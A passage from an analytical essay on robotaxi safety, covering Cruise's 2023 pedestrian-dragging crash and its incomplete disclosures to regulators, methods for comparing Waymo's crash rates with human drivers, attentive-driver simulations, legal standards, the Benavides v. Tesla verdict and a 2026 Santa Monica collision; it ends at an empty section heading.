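The robotaxi drove on because its software located the impact in the wrong place. In the last moments before contact, the sensors used to locate collisions could detect only the woman's raised leg, and the software recorded a side collision instead of a frontal one. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop. A side collision counted as less serious, so the software tried to pull over into the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but a map error kept the software from detecting this.

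The car waited a twentieth of a second before moving again. Cruise's remote assistants connected within about five seconds, but by then the car was already dragging the pedestrian. A camera on its left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not identify them as a person. The car stopped only because her body made one wheel turn at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a fault. Otherwise it could have continued for up to 100 feet.

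Cruise had designed the manoeuvre to clear the road after a minor collision. Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged this design, and argues that a car that has hit something unidentified should wait for a remote assistant. Waiting would briefly delay traffic after each such collision.

The Nissan's driver also stopped briefly and then left, so not every human behaves like Exponent's attentive driver. But regulators would not accept a hit-and-run driver as the standard for a robotaxi.

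### Correcting the story

The fire department's first statement described a woman pinned beneath an autonomous vehicle and did not mention the Nissan. Early news stories blamed Cruise. Within minutes, the company had a 14-second video showing that the Nissan had hit her first. According to Quinn Emanuel, executives felt "under siege", and the company's crisis meetings soon focused almost entirely on the press.

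At 12:53 a.m., Cruise issued a statement blaming the Nissan's driver. Its staff showed reporters a clip that ended before the dragging and told them that the Cruise car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". Quinn Emanuel found that the people who drafted that claim did not yet know it was false.

At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, told colleagues that the car had moved again, apparently with the woman underneath. By 7 a.m. more than 100 employees had heard about it, including senior leaders. The leaders discussed correcting the statement but decided not to, because they thought editing it would hurt their credibility. Staff kept telling reporters about the "complete stop" well into the afternoon, and several news outlets published it. The public first learned of the dragging on 6 October, when Forbes quoted a local politician.

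Cruise preferred to compare its car with the Nissan's driver. When the chief operating officer told senior colleagues that the Cruise car had moved again, the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, suggested simulating what a Cruise car would have done in the Nissan's position. Vogt thought the result "might be quite powerful", according to messages reproduced in Dan Luu's detailed notes on the report, and the chief operating officer suspected that a Cruise car would never have hit the pedestrian. That may well be true, but it doesn't help explain why the real Cruise car drove on after the collision.

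Quinn Emanuel's report also says that the accident would never have happened "but for a human hit-and-run driver". Koopman calls this narrowly true. The Nissan was a but-for cause of everything that followed. So was the woman's decision to cross, and the software was a but-for cause of the dragging. Cruise was right to correct the early stories, but it wrongly treated the cause of the first collision as the only thing anyone needed to know.

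### A video without commentary

On 3 October Cruise briefed two regulators that could restrict its cars, NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless vehicles. It planned to play a 45-second video that included the dragging and then wait for questions. Before the NHTSA meeting, Cruise's deputy general counsel called the second movement the "biggest issue", and the team prepared an answer in case anyone asked.

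Wood was playing the video from home over a poor internet connection, and the picture kept freezing or going blank. At least two participants recalled that he paused it after the impact to take questions and never restarted it. No one from Cruise described the part that officials had missed.

The DMV meeting an hour later went much the same way. DMV officials say they never saw the dragging. Quinn Emanuel thinks Cruise probably tried to show them the full video, though a forensic check of Wood's computer was inconclusive. Cruise's chief legal officer, who attended, says he left unaware of the dragging because he had been watching the officials' reactions instead of the screen. Afterwards, according to Luu's notes, the deputy general counsel wrote to a colleague that "no regulator has really clued in that we moved".

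The video did inform San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials at a third meeting that afternoon. The connection held, and they watched the footage as many as six times. One official asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and Cruise confirmed that it was. So a video can inform officials if they see all of it and have time to study it. But viewers who have just watched two cars hit someone may not notice what happens next, and Cruise could have told them in one sentence that the car moved with the woman underneath it.

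Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 p.m. An hour later it filed a written report that left out the dragging, although the agency required a description of events before, during and after the crash. A paralegal had drafted the report and a senior lawyer approved the text. A week later, Cruise told NHTSA in a second report that there were no updates. It included the dragging in a third report in early November, at GM's urging.

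Quinn Emanuel found no proof that employees had meant to mislead regulators. It argued that employees trying to hide facts from the DMV would hardly have sent NHTSA the full video showing them. This is a reasonable point about the meetings, but it doesn't explain why nobody who noticed the misunderstanding corrected it. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, is harsher about Cruise's dealings with the press. He writes in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that Cruise misled the public and that at some point this became intentional.

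### The proceedings

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars might not respond safely to an incident involving a pedestrian and that Cruise had failed to disclose the pullover. Cruise could still test cars with human safety drivers. It then halted driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars to update their software. Cruise said the new version would have kept the car stationary on 2 October.

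The later penalties were about what Cruise had told regulators:

| Proceeding | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| DMV suspension, October 2023 | The car's behaviour and the failure to disclose | Cruise never resumed driverless service in California |
| Recall, November 2023 | The car's behaviour | New software for 950 cars |
| California Public Utilities Commission, June 2024 | The failure to disclose | $112,500 penalty |
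| NHTSA consent order, September 2024 | Incomplete crash reports | $1.5 million penalty and closer supervision |
| Federal criminal case, November 2024 | A false report | $500,000 fine and a three-year agreement |
| NHTSA defect investigation | The cars' behaviour around pedestrians | Closed after Cruise stopped operating |

The Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, complained that Cruise had withheld information about the dragging for 15 days. Cruise replied that an employee had offered to show the full video on 3 October, but the commission's analyst denied this under oath. Cruise first offered to pay $75,000, and the commission settled for a higher amount.

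The consent order also required Cruise to submit a plan for improving its compliance (Fortune, 2024). Cruise had to file regular reports on its operations and meet NHTSA every quarter (Transport Topics, *Cruise Penalized Over Incomplete Reports on Robotaxi Crash*). The order records that Cruise had reviewed its earlier crash reports and amended four others to add missing details about how the automation had behaved. NHTSA attached the corrected versions to the order.

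In the criminal case, prosecutors charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the agency's investigation. Cruise accepted responsibility, as the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California reports in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. That is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding that nobody had tried to mislead regulators, although the finding was provisional and made ten months earlier. The prosecutors agreed not to pursue the charge if Cruise met its obligations for three years. They gave Cruise credit for publishing the Quinn Emanuel report and for ensuring that the employees responsible no longer worked at the company.

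In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, citing the time and money needed to expand and growing competition. It had spent more than $10 billion on the business. Cruise had already settled with the injured woman, reportedly for between $8 million and $12 million, so no civil jury had to decide how much of her suffering the dragging had caused.

### If Cruise had told them at once

If Cruise had described the dragging on 3 October, the commission's case, the consent order and the criminal charge would have had no basis in this crash. The recall and the defect investigation would probably have happened anyway. NHTSA had the full video within hours, and the investigation it opened on 16 October also covered three other incidents involving pedestrians.

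The DMV's decision is harder to predict. Its first reason for suspending the permits would have applied even if Cruise had been fully open, because the whole fleet was running the same software. But the DMV had the full video by 13 October and let the cars keep operating for another 11 days. During that time its officials accused Cruise of misleading them, and a political consultant warned the company that the officials were furious. In August, after a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, the DMV had asked the company to halve its fleet but had not suspended its permits.

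If Cruise had been candid, it would probably have faced demands for a software fix, and perhaps a short suspension while it made one. Koopman thinks poor disclosure, more than the crash itself, was arguably the main reason operations had to shut down. Poor disclosure does seem to explain the severity of the DMV's response, though the evidence is circumstantial. Quinn Emanuel didn't interview DMV officials, who may have spent the 11 days assessing the software.

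It is even less clear whether GM would have kept the business. If Cruise had returned to the streets promptly, it would have avoided losing more than a year of revenue and probably kept some of its leaders, but robotaxis would still have been expensive and Waymo would still have competed for passengers.

### A good record or an unreliable company

Cruise's defenders can argue that one freak crash ended a service that was safer than human drivers. In September 2023 the company said its cars had 65% fewer collisions over their first million driverless miles than human ride-hail drivers in a comparable setting, and 74% fewer collisions with a meaningful risk of injury. Cruise described the October crash as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. Vogt called the crash an "edge case". When engineers asked on 3 October whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix, he and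 the chief operating officer refused, citing the cars' overall record.

Five million miles is too few to show whether Cruise's cars were less deadly than human drivers. American drivers kill about 1.3 people per 100 million miles, so even a fleet five times as deadly would probably not have killed anyone over that distance. The claim about injuries is hard to reconcile with a later count by NHTSA, which found five collisions between Cruise cars and pedestrians, three of them causing injury, though the count may include cars with safety drivers or a longer period. Collision rates also omit harms that critics raised, such as robotaxis obstructing emergency crews.

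Even if Cruise's figures were right, they were a poor reason to leave a known fault in the fleet. Cruise had a fix within about a month, and until then it could have put safety drivers back in the cars.

Smith warns that the summary "a driverless car dragged a pedestrian" is as incomplete as Cruise's first statement, because it leaves out the driver who fled and the tens of thousands of people who die on American roads every year. That is a good argument against banning all robotaxis, but California did not ban them all. Waymo continued to operate in San Francisco, so residents kept whatever safety benefit its cars offered.

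The other explanation for Cruise's treatment is that regulators were responding to a separate danger, which was that they could not rely on the company for facts. If the company that holds the logs and video leaves out the worst part of a crash, officials cannot judge whether its cars should stay on the road. It is also much easier to penalise a company for the omission than for causing the injury, because officials do not have to decide whether an attentive driver would have avoided the woman.

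This argument has a weakness. The DMV said that Cruise's silence put the public at risk, but NHTSA had the full video from the first day and did not stop the cars either. Prompt disclosure would have given the DMV ten more days to act, but nobody can say whether it would have done so. Still, the four other incomplete reports suggest that the problem would have recurred, and writing a full account takes a company almost no effort.

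On balance, the suspension was justified when the DMV imposed it, because it addressed an established fault and a pattern of poor disclosure and left Cruise a way to return. Smith doubts that the company had learned to be open. Even in the published annex, Cruise blacked out the number of cameras on its cars.

California's rules left the DMV relying on a conversation with Cruise to learn about the crash. The state had a collision form that asked for a written description, but Cruise understood it to apply only to cars with testing permits. The car that dragged the woman was operating under a deployment permit for commercial service, so Cruise did not file the form.

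## Measuring machines against human drivers: crash rates, simulations and legal tests, 2016 to 2026

Cruise defended itself with its average record, while its critics asked what a careful driver would have done in one crash on Market Street. Researchers have developed calculations for both arguments. They can compare a fleet's crashes per mile with those of human drivers, or simulate what a human driver would have done in the robotaxi's place. Lawmakers have also started to define the human driver that a machine has to match.

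### 275 million miles

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation think tank, Kalra and Paddock asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they kill fewer people than human drivers do. They used an American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles.

Suppose a fleet has exactly that death rate, r, and drives n miles. If deaths occur independently, the chance that it kills nobody is e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that its true rate is below r, we need that chance to be no higher than 5%, so that luck is an unlikely explanation for the clean record:

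e^(−rn) = 0.05

n = −ln(0.05) / r = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the example of a fleet of 100 cars, which would have to drive day and night at 25 mph for twelve and a half years to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers. Paddock said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2016) that the most any developer had logged was about 1.3 million miles, and even 10 million would not be enough. A fleet as deadly as human drivers has a 90% chance of covering 10 million miles without killing anyone.

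A driving record without deaths only sets an upper limit on the death rate. To measure the rate to within 20%, researchers would need data on about 96 deaths. At human drivers' death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles.

If a fleet has one death, the 275 million miles required rise to 435 million, because the calculation has to allow for the chance of one death as well as none. But one death doesn't show that a fleet is worse than human drivers unless it comes very early. A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers has a 5% chance of a death in its first 4.7 million miles. Uber's test cars had driven roughly 3 million miles when one of them killed Elaine Herzberg, which on its own is some statistical evidence that they were worse than human drivers. But several companies were testing at the time, and any of them could have had the first death, which weakens that evidence. If a fleet's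 only death comes between 4.7 million and 435 million miles, the count can't show whether the fleet is better or worse than human drivers, so investigators have to examine the crash.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, is now close to RAND's figure. It says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, and they add millions more every week. But RAND's figure assumes no deaths, and Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. A statistic that ignores fault has to include that crash. The national death rate also covers freeways and country roads, where Waymo has driven little. The company says it still has too few miles to test for a difference in deaths, and it does not publish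 a separate death rate.

### Waymo's crash rates

Injuries are far more common than deaths, so researchers can detect a difference in injury rates sooner. Waymo compares its crashes with a human benchmark built from state records of police-reported crashes and miles driven in the counties where it operates. The benchmark excludes freeways and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of them are not reported to police.

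The crash rates for humans and machines both count vehicles involved in crashes, rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Comparing a fleet's crashes per mile with the one-in-200 figure makes the fleet look twice as dangerous as it is.

Waymo's newest peer-reviewed study, which Kusano and colleagues published in 2025, applied this approach to 56.7 million miles. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes. The pattern has held since, with 15 such injury crashes over 271.3 million miles, compared with 404 expected of human drivers. For rear-end crashes, where the car behind is often to blame, the figures were 88 and 169.

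The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Claims are useful because they reflect who had to pay. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general. Compared with drivers of recent models, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

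The most independent study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started with the crash reports that NHTSA has required since 2021. Many of these describe scrapes that no ordinary driver would report, so the researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and company branding. They counted both "yes" and "maybe" answers, which makes Waymo's record look worse, and were left with 159 crashes, 64 of which involved driverless Waymos.

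| Study | Miles (millions) | Outcome | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 | Crashes with serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 | Crashes with any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 | Crashes that set off an airbag | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
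| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 | Injury claims | 2 | 26 | 92% (72–99%) |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 | Property damage claims | 9 | 78 | 88% (78–95%) |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021 to 2024 | 50.0 | Crashes a person would report | 64 | 203 | 68% (60–75%) |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021 to 2024 | 50.0 | Crashes with injury | 14 | 74 | 81% (68–89%) |

The intervals in the last two rows come from the IIHS study. The others are rough calculations that treat the human rate as exactly known, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

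### How good is the human benchmark?

The studies all find that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers, but their estimates of the human crash rate differ widely. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the figure from Teoh and colleagues at IIHS is about 1.3. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes raises the human rate by nearly half, which explains some of the gap. Geography probably explains much of the rest, because Waymo's benchmark is weighted towards the crowded districts where its cars work, whereas the IIHS area includes Oakland and other places around the bay. The official mileage figures that IIHS used for San Francisco also jumped in 2024, possibly because of an error.

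Waymo's rate in the city was 0.67, which is 90% below its benchmark but only 47% below the lower one. The second comparison is unfair to Waymo, because Waymo's count includes minor injuries that police would never hear about. When Teoh and colleagues counted only crashes that a person would report, they found 76% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, but only 35% fewer crashes of all kinds. It seems safe to conclude that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile on these streets than human drivers do, but the 90% figure depends heavily on the area chosen for the benchmark.

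Another objection, from analysts cited by Quartz (2026), is that the cars keep to urban roads mapped in advance. Excluding freeways from the human data partly addresses this. Nobody can adjust for the time of day, because human mileage is available only as an annual average. This may well make Waymo look worse than it should. Crash rates are higher late at night, and 41% of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If robotaxis do more of their driving at night, a fair human benchmark would be higher.

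Almost half of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS study were empty when they crashed, so there were fewer people to hurt. Waymo replies, convincingly, that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen about as much as injury crashes. The company is less convincing on whether cheap robotaxis could increase traffic enough to cancel the benefit. It says total mileage would have to rise by more than 80%, but that doesn't follow from an 80% lower crash rate. A robotaxi that replaces a human driver could cover five times the distance before it had as many crashes. But if the passenger would otherwise have taken the train, every mile adds to the number of crashes on the road.

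Waymo employees wrote much of this research. The company publishes its data so that others can check the results, and if it left crashes out of its reports to NHTSA, it would risk the kind of penalties Cruise faced. Teoh and colleagues classified the crashes themselves, but they used Waymo's mileage figures, and two of them had earlier written a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers. The mileage deserves an outside audit, since missing miles were enough to produce the flawed 40% figure for Tesla.

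Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, raises a different problem in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Waymo's software keeps changing, so its crash record partly reflects versions no longer in use. Waymo pools all versions because splitting them would leave too few crashes to analyse. More than a third of its miles date from the first half of 2026, which makes the record more current, but a fault introduced by an update in the past month would barely affect the total.

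Deaths are still too rare for any of these studies to compare fatality rates reliably. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in 50 million Waymo miles. At the human rate in their data, human drivers would average 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance and would have a one in three chance of having none.

David Harkey, the president of IIHS, concluded in its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". That is fair, provided "human drivers" means everyone on the road, including drunk and distracted people.

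### Other companies

No comparable evidence exists for most other operators, because they publish little or no mileage and no national rule requires them to. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes that a person would have reported, but they could not say how many to expect from human drivers. They judged that the Cruise car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 22% of them, compared with 16% for Waymo, though the difference could be due to chance because there were so few crashes.

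Researchers can still compare the share of crashes that fall into each type. If 30% of one company's crashes happen at intersections and 45% of human drivers' do, the company's cars compare better with human drivers at intersections than elsewhere. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* uses this method for driverless cars from 2021 to 2024. The method doesn't need mileage data, but without it the method can't show whether a company's cars crash too often overall.

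*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates the missing mileage, putting all automated driving in the United States at about 187 million miles in 2025. It calculates that incidents involving injury or damage fell from 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025. The number of incidents nearly doubled over the same period, so the count alone would have suggested that the risk was rising. The estimate is shaky because it scales up Waymo's mileage using two figures for Waymo's market share, one of which is its share of crash reports. Using that figure as a share of mileage assumes that every company crashes equally often, but the mileage is needed to find out whether they do.

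### Simulating an attentive driver

Waymo would like to compare its crash rate with that of attentive drivers, but nobody records how many miles people drive attentively. It therefore simulates one. Its attentive-driver model, called NIEON (for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"), works in roughly four steps:

1. Analysts identify when the conflict became visible and how quickly it became obvious. A child running into the road is an obvious danger almost at once, whereas a car drifting out of its lane becomes one gradually. Waymo calls this interval the ramp-up time.
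2. The model assigns a response time, based on real drivers who were looking at the road when a conflict began. The longer the ramp-up time, the longer the response takes.
3. The simulated driver brakes, swerves or does both, about as hard as a person would.
4. The simulation shows whether the vehicles still collide and at what speed, from which analysts can estimate the risk of serious injury.

The taxi crash outside the concert hall shows how much depends on the first two steps. The operator assumed a driver who needed one second to respond and would have hit the woman at 28 mph. But an attentive driver who responded in 0.6 seconds would have hit her at 19 mph, and one who needed 1.4 seconds would have hit her at 34 mph without braking. The starting time matters just as much. If her shoulder was visible 0.3 seconds before she stepped out, the one-second driver would have hit her at 21 mph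 instead of 28. When a company announces a single speed for "a human driver", readers can't evaluate the claim without knowing which response time and starting time it chose.

Waymo also uses the model as a pass mark. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how the company runs its software through a set of simulated conflicts started by other road users, then compares the number of collisions and injuries with the simulated human's results. Waymo can adjust the simulated human's response time, much like choosing a different percentile of the population. This is a sensible way to run a test, but it lets the company being tested set the difficulty.

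There is some good evidence that such models behave like people, but not much. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) tested a newer model more rigorously than most, using data that had not been used to tune it. The data came from 52 people in a driving simulator in Guelph, Canada, each of whom met three dangerous situations at intersections. The researchers used only each person's first response, 26 for each type of situation, because people reacted differently once they expected trouble. Twenty-six responses may be enough to check a typical reaction, but they provide little information about the fastest or slowest drivers. People in a simulator may also react differently than they would on the road because they know they can't be hurt.

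A more basic limit is that the model starts when the conflict starts and takes the car's speed as given. In the lawsuit over the taxi, it can therefore be used to answer the operator's question but not her lawyer's. The same limit applies to Waymo's claim that an attentive driver would have hit a child in Santa Monica at 14 mph.

### The fatal crashes in Chandler

Researchers can also use simulation to study deaths, which are too rare to compare by rate. Waymo researchers reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where the company was operating. They then replaced one of the vehicles with a simulated Waymo.

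In 52 simulations the Waymo replaced the vehicle that had started the crash, and it avoided every crash. A car that keeps to the speed limit and stops at red lights will start few fatal crashes, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. In the other 39 the Waymo replaced the vehicle that had to respond to someone else's mistake, and it avoided 82% of the crashes and made another 10% less severe. In the remaining three, another vehicle hit it from behind. Waymo cites the study as evidence that its cars could greatly reduce deaths.

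A follow-up study tested the attentive-driver model on 16 of the crashes. The model avoided 10 of them (62.5%) and the Waymo avoided 12 (75%), so a sober, attentive human driver could have achieved most of the benefit in these cases. The Waymo reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for the model.

The Chandler study includes only crashes that human drivers failed to avoid, a bias that adding more such crashes would not remove. It leaves out situations that people handled without trouble but a computer might not, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light. The simulations can therefore estimate how many deaths the software would prevent, but not how many it would cause. Only driving on real roads can reveal that, so the crash rates are stronger evidence, even though they can't yet show how the software affects the number of deaths.

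### Three legal standards

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, was the first international rule to define a human driver's performance in numbers. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, with a person ready to take over. The system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and the regulation's guidance uses a model of a "competent and careful" driver to define what is preventable. If another car cuts in, this driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The brakes then need 0.6 seconds to reach full force. Manufacturers and regulators can tell in advance whether a system passes. But the numbers were chosen for a few motorway situations and would be little help in judging how a robotaxi responds to a crowd.

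Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers far more situations and contains no such numbers. It requires the government to write safety principles that meet two aims. Authorised vehicles must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and roads in Great Britain must be safer with the vehicles than they would be without them. The first aim is a higher standard than matching the average driver. The second depends on a counterfactual about the whole country, so it would also cover extra traffic and passengers who would otherwise have taken the train. The government called for evidence on the principles in 2025. It planned to allow small commercial services from spring 2026 and to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027.

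In the United States, federal vehicle standards have traditionally covered equipment such as brakes and airbags, while states have regulated driving. William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman have proposed that courts treat a car's driving software as a driver, so that the manufacturer would pay if the software drove in a way that would be negligent for a person. The victim would not have to find the fault in the code, which can require costly experts and access to company secrets. A good average safety record would be no defence, just as thirty years without an accident does not excuse a driver who runs a red light. Mark Geistfeld, another law professor, gives average safety much more weight, and has argued that a manufacturer whose tests show its cars to be at least twice as safe as conventional ones should be considered to have met its duty to design them safely.

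| Standard | The human in the comparison | What it judges |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | A competent and careful driver with fixed response times | Specific motorway situations, before approval |
| UK Act, first aim | Careful and competent drivers | The safety of authorised vehicles |
| UK Act, second aim | Everyone on the road if the vehicles did not exist | Road safety across Great Britain |
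| Widen and Koopman's proposal | A reasonable driver in the same situation | One crash, afterwards |
| Geistfeld's proposal | Conventional vehicles on average | Test results for the whole design |

Widen and Koopman's proposal suits compensation because it applies to the specific crash that injured the victim. But it may set too low a standard for machines, since it would excuse the Cruise car on Market Street for reacting only as fast as a person.

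### Safe on average, at fault in one crash

A self-driving fleet that prevents far more crashes than it causes can still cause a crash that any attentive driver would have avoided, such as driving through a barrier and hitting a road worker. The worker would be right to sue, even though a regulator would be right to let the fleet operate.

Conversely, a fleet can do well in every reconstruction of a pedestrian crash and still have more crashes than human drivers. Suppose its cars brake faster than any attentive driver when someone steps into the road, but also brake hard for shadows and plastic bags, so other cars keep running into them. Waymo's collision avoidance tests would not detect this problem, because they include only conflicts that somebody else starts.

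In California, three Waymo cars entered a construction zone on Route 101 that was closed to traffic, and another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding traffic back. Nobody was hurt and the cars hit nothing. On 11 November 2026, the state's DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" and barred its driverless cars from freeways, as Sataua reports. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every city.

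Jonathan Adkins, head of the association of state highway safety offices, had argued that summer that people should judge these cars on data from millions of miles and not overreact to "a single viral video", according to Smart Cities Dive. That is good advice for deciding whether to allow robotaxis at all, but Waymo's crash record has little bearing on the freeway ban. The comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, and it leaves out cars that stray through a construction zone without hitting anyone.

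The better evidence is that the problem came back after similar incidents in May had led to an earlier restriction and Waymo had made changes that were supposed to fix it. Nobody seems to have worked out how often human drivers enter closed construction zones, so the DMV could not show that Waymo's cars do it more often. It still had reason to act, because a car that hit a road crew at freeway speed could kill several people. The ban applies only to freeways, and it ends when Waymo can show that its cars detect construction zones and emergency vehicles. If the DMV has overestimated the danger, the main harm is slower journeys, plus any crashes that happen when passengers choose a human driver for the freeway instead.

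## Road cases of 2025 and 2026: a jury verdict, school buses and a child struck in Santa Monica

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash, even though it put two thirds of the blame on the driver. The jurors had to decide what would have prevented one death, and crash rates for whole fleets did not help them do so.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, pushing it into two people. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Autopilot had detected both the stop sign and the Tahoe, according to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*.

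Tesla blamed McGee, the driver. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* recounts that a jury had cleared the company in an earlier case, the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, in which the driver had been drinking. But Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders who had never agreed to supervise the car. McGee settled with the plaintiffs, and Tesla reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

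The plaintiffs argued that a better-designed car would have prevented the crash. They said the Tesla lacked a limit on where drivers could use Autopilot, a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane.

Automatic braking would have acted on the car directly, but it would have had to override McGee, who was pressing the accelerator. A camera would have helped only if he had responded to a warning in time. A limit on where Autopilot worked would have helped only by changing what he did, and without Autopilot he might have kept his eyes on the road or might have reached for the phone anyway.

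Tesla's supporters compare the car with others on sale at the time. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed jointly by several business groups, argues that no car in 2019 could have prevented the consequences of McGee's recklessness. Florida law requires courts to judge a design by what was known when the manufacturer made the product, but the statute refers to scientific and technical knowledge, which can be well ahead of what carmakers sell. The plaintiffs did not need hindsight to suggest better detection of inattention, because the NTSB had asked Tesla for it in 2017, after Joshua Brown's death. The Chamber's comparison also leaves out an ordinary car without Autopilot, whose driver might have been more careful.

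The brief is more persuasive about side effects. A car that brakes for hazards outside its lane will sometimes brake unnecessarily, and the car behind may hit it. Jurors hear about the death that such a feature might have prevented, but nobody can show them the crashes it would have caused.

The jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. These figures are shares of blame, not estimates of the chance that a different design would have saved Benavides Leon. Jurors who were certain it would have could still have blamed McGee more. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensatory damages was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million to punish the company.

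Insurance Journal reports that in February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in August. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked that court to throw out the judgment, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. The punitive damages would then be about $128 million if the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* adds that the trial judge had sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations. The company had denied that some of the crash data existed, but an outside researcher recovered it.

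The verdict did not lead to a new safety rule in Florida. A state senator proposed limiting manufacturers' liability for such systems, but the bill died in committee in March 2026. Tesla had already strengthened Autopilot's checks on drivers in the December 2023 recall, so the damages punish a design it no longer uses. If the award survives the appeal, it may still deter other carmakers.

### A child on 24th Street

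On 23 January 2026 a Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She got up, walked to the kerb and reported only minor injuries. Waymo said a human driver would have hit her much harder.

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the basic facts. At about 8:30 on a clear, dry morning, the robotaxi dropped off a passenger in front of the school, turned left and drove up 24th Street with nobody inside. Five vehicles were queuing for the stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, on the side away from the robotaxi. She went to the front of the car and crossed quickly through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The robotaxi was travelling at 17 mph and braked, but hit her near its right headlight. The speed limit there, in a school zone, was 25 mph, but a 15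 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier.

Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV. By its account, the car slowed to under 6 mph before it hit her, while a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The 14 mph figure comes from a simulation with an attentive-driver model.

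Both impact speeds come from Waymo, which also gave the 6 mph figure in its crash report to NHTSA. The NTSB's preliminary account confirms the 17 mph figure but gives no speed at impact.

Waymo's comparison starts when the girl appears, with the simulated human already driving at 17 mph. NHTSA is asking about the period before that. Five days after the collision, it opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", according to *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (NHTSA, 2026). It noted that the collision happened at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The operator and the lawyer in the concert hall example disagreed in the same way. The robotaxi may have reacted faster than any person could and still have been going too fast.

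### How much slower would have been enough?

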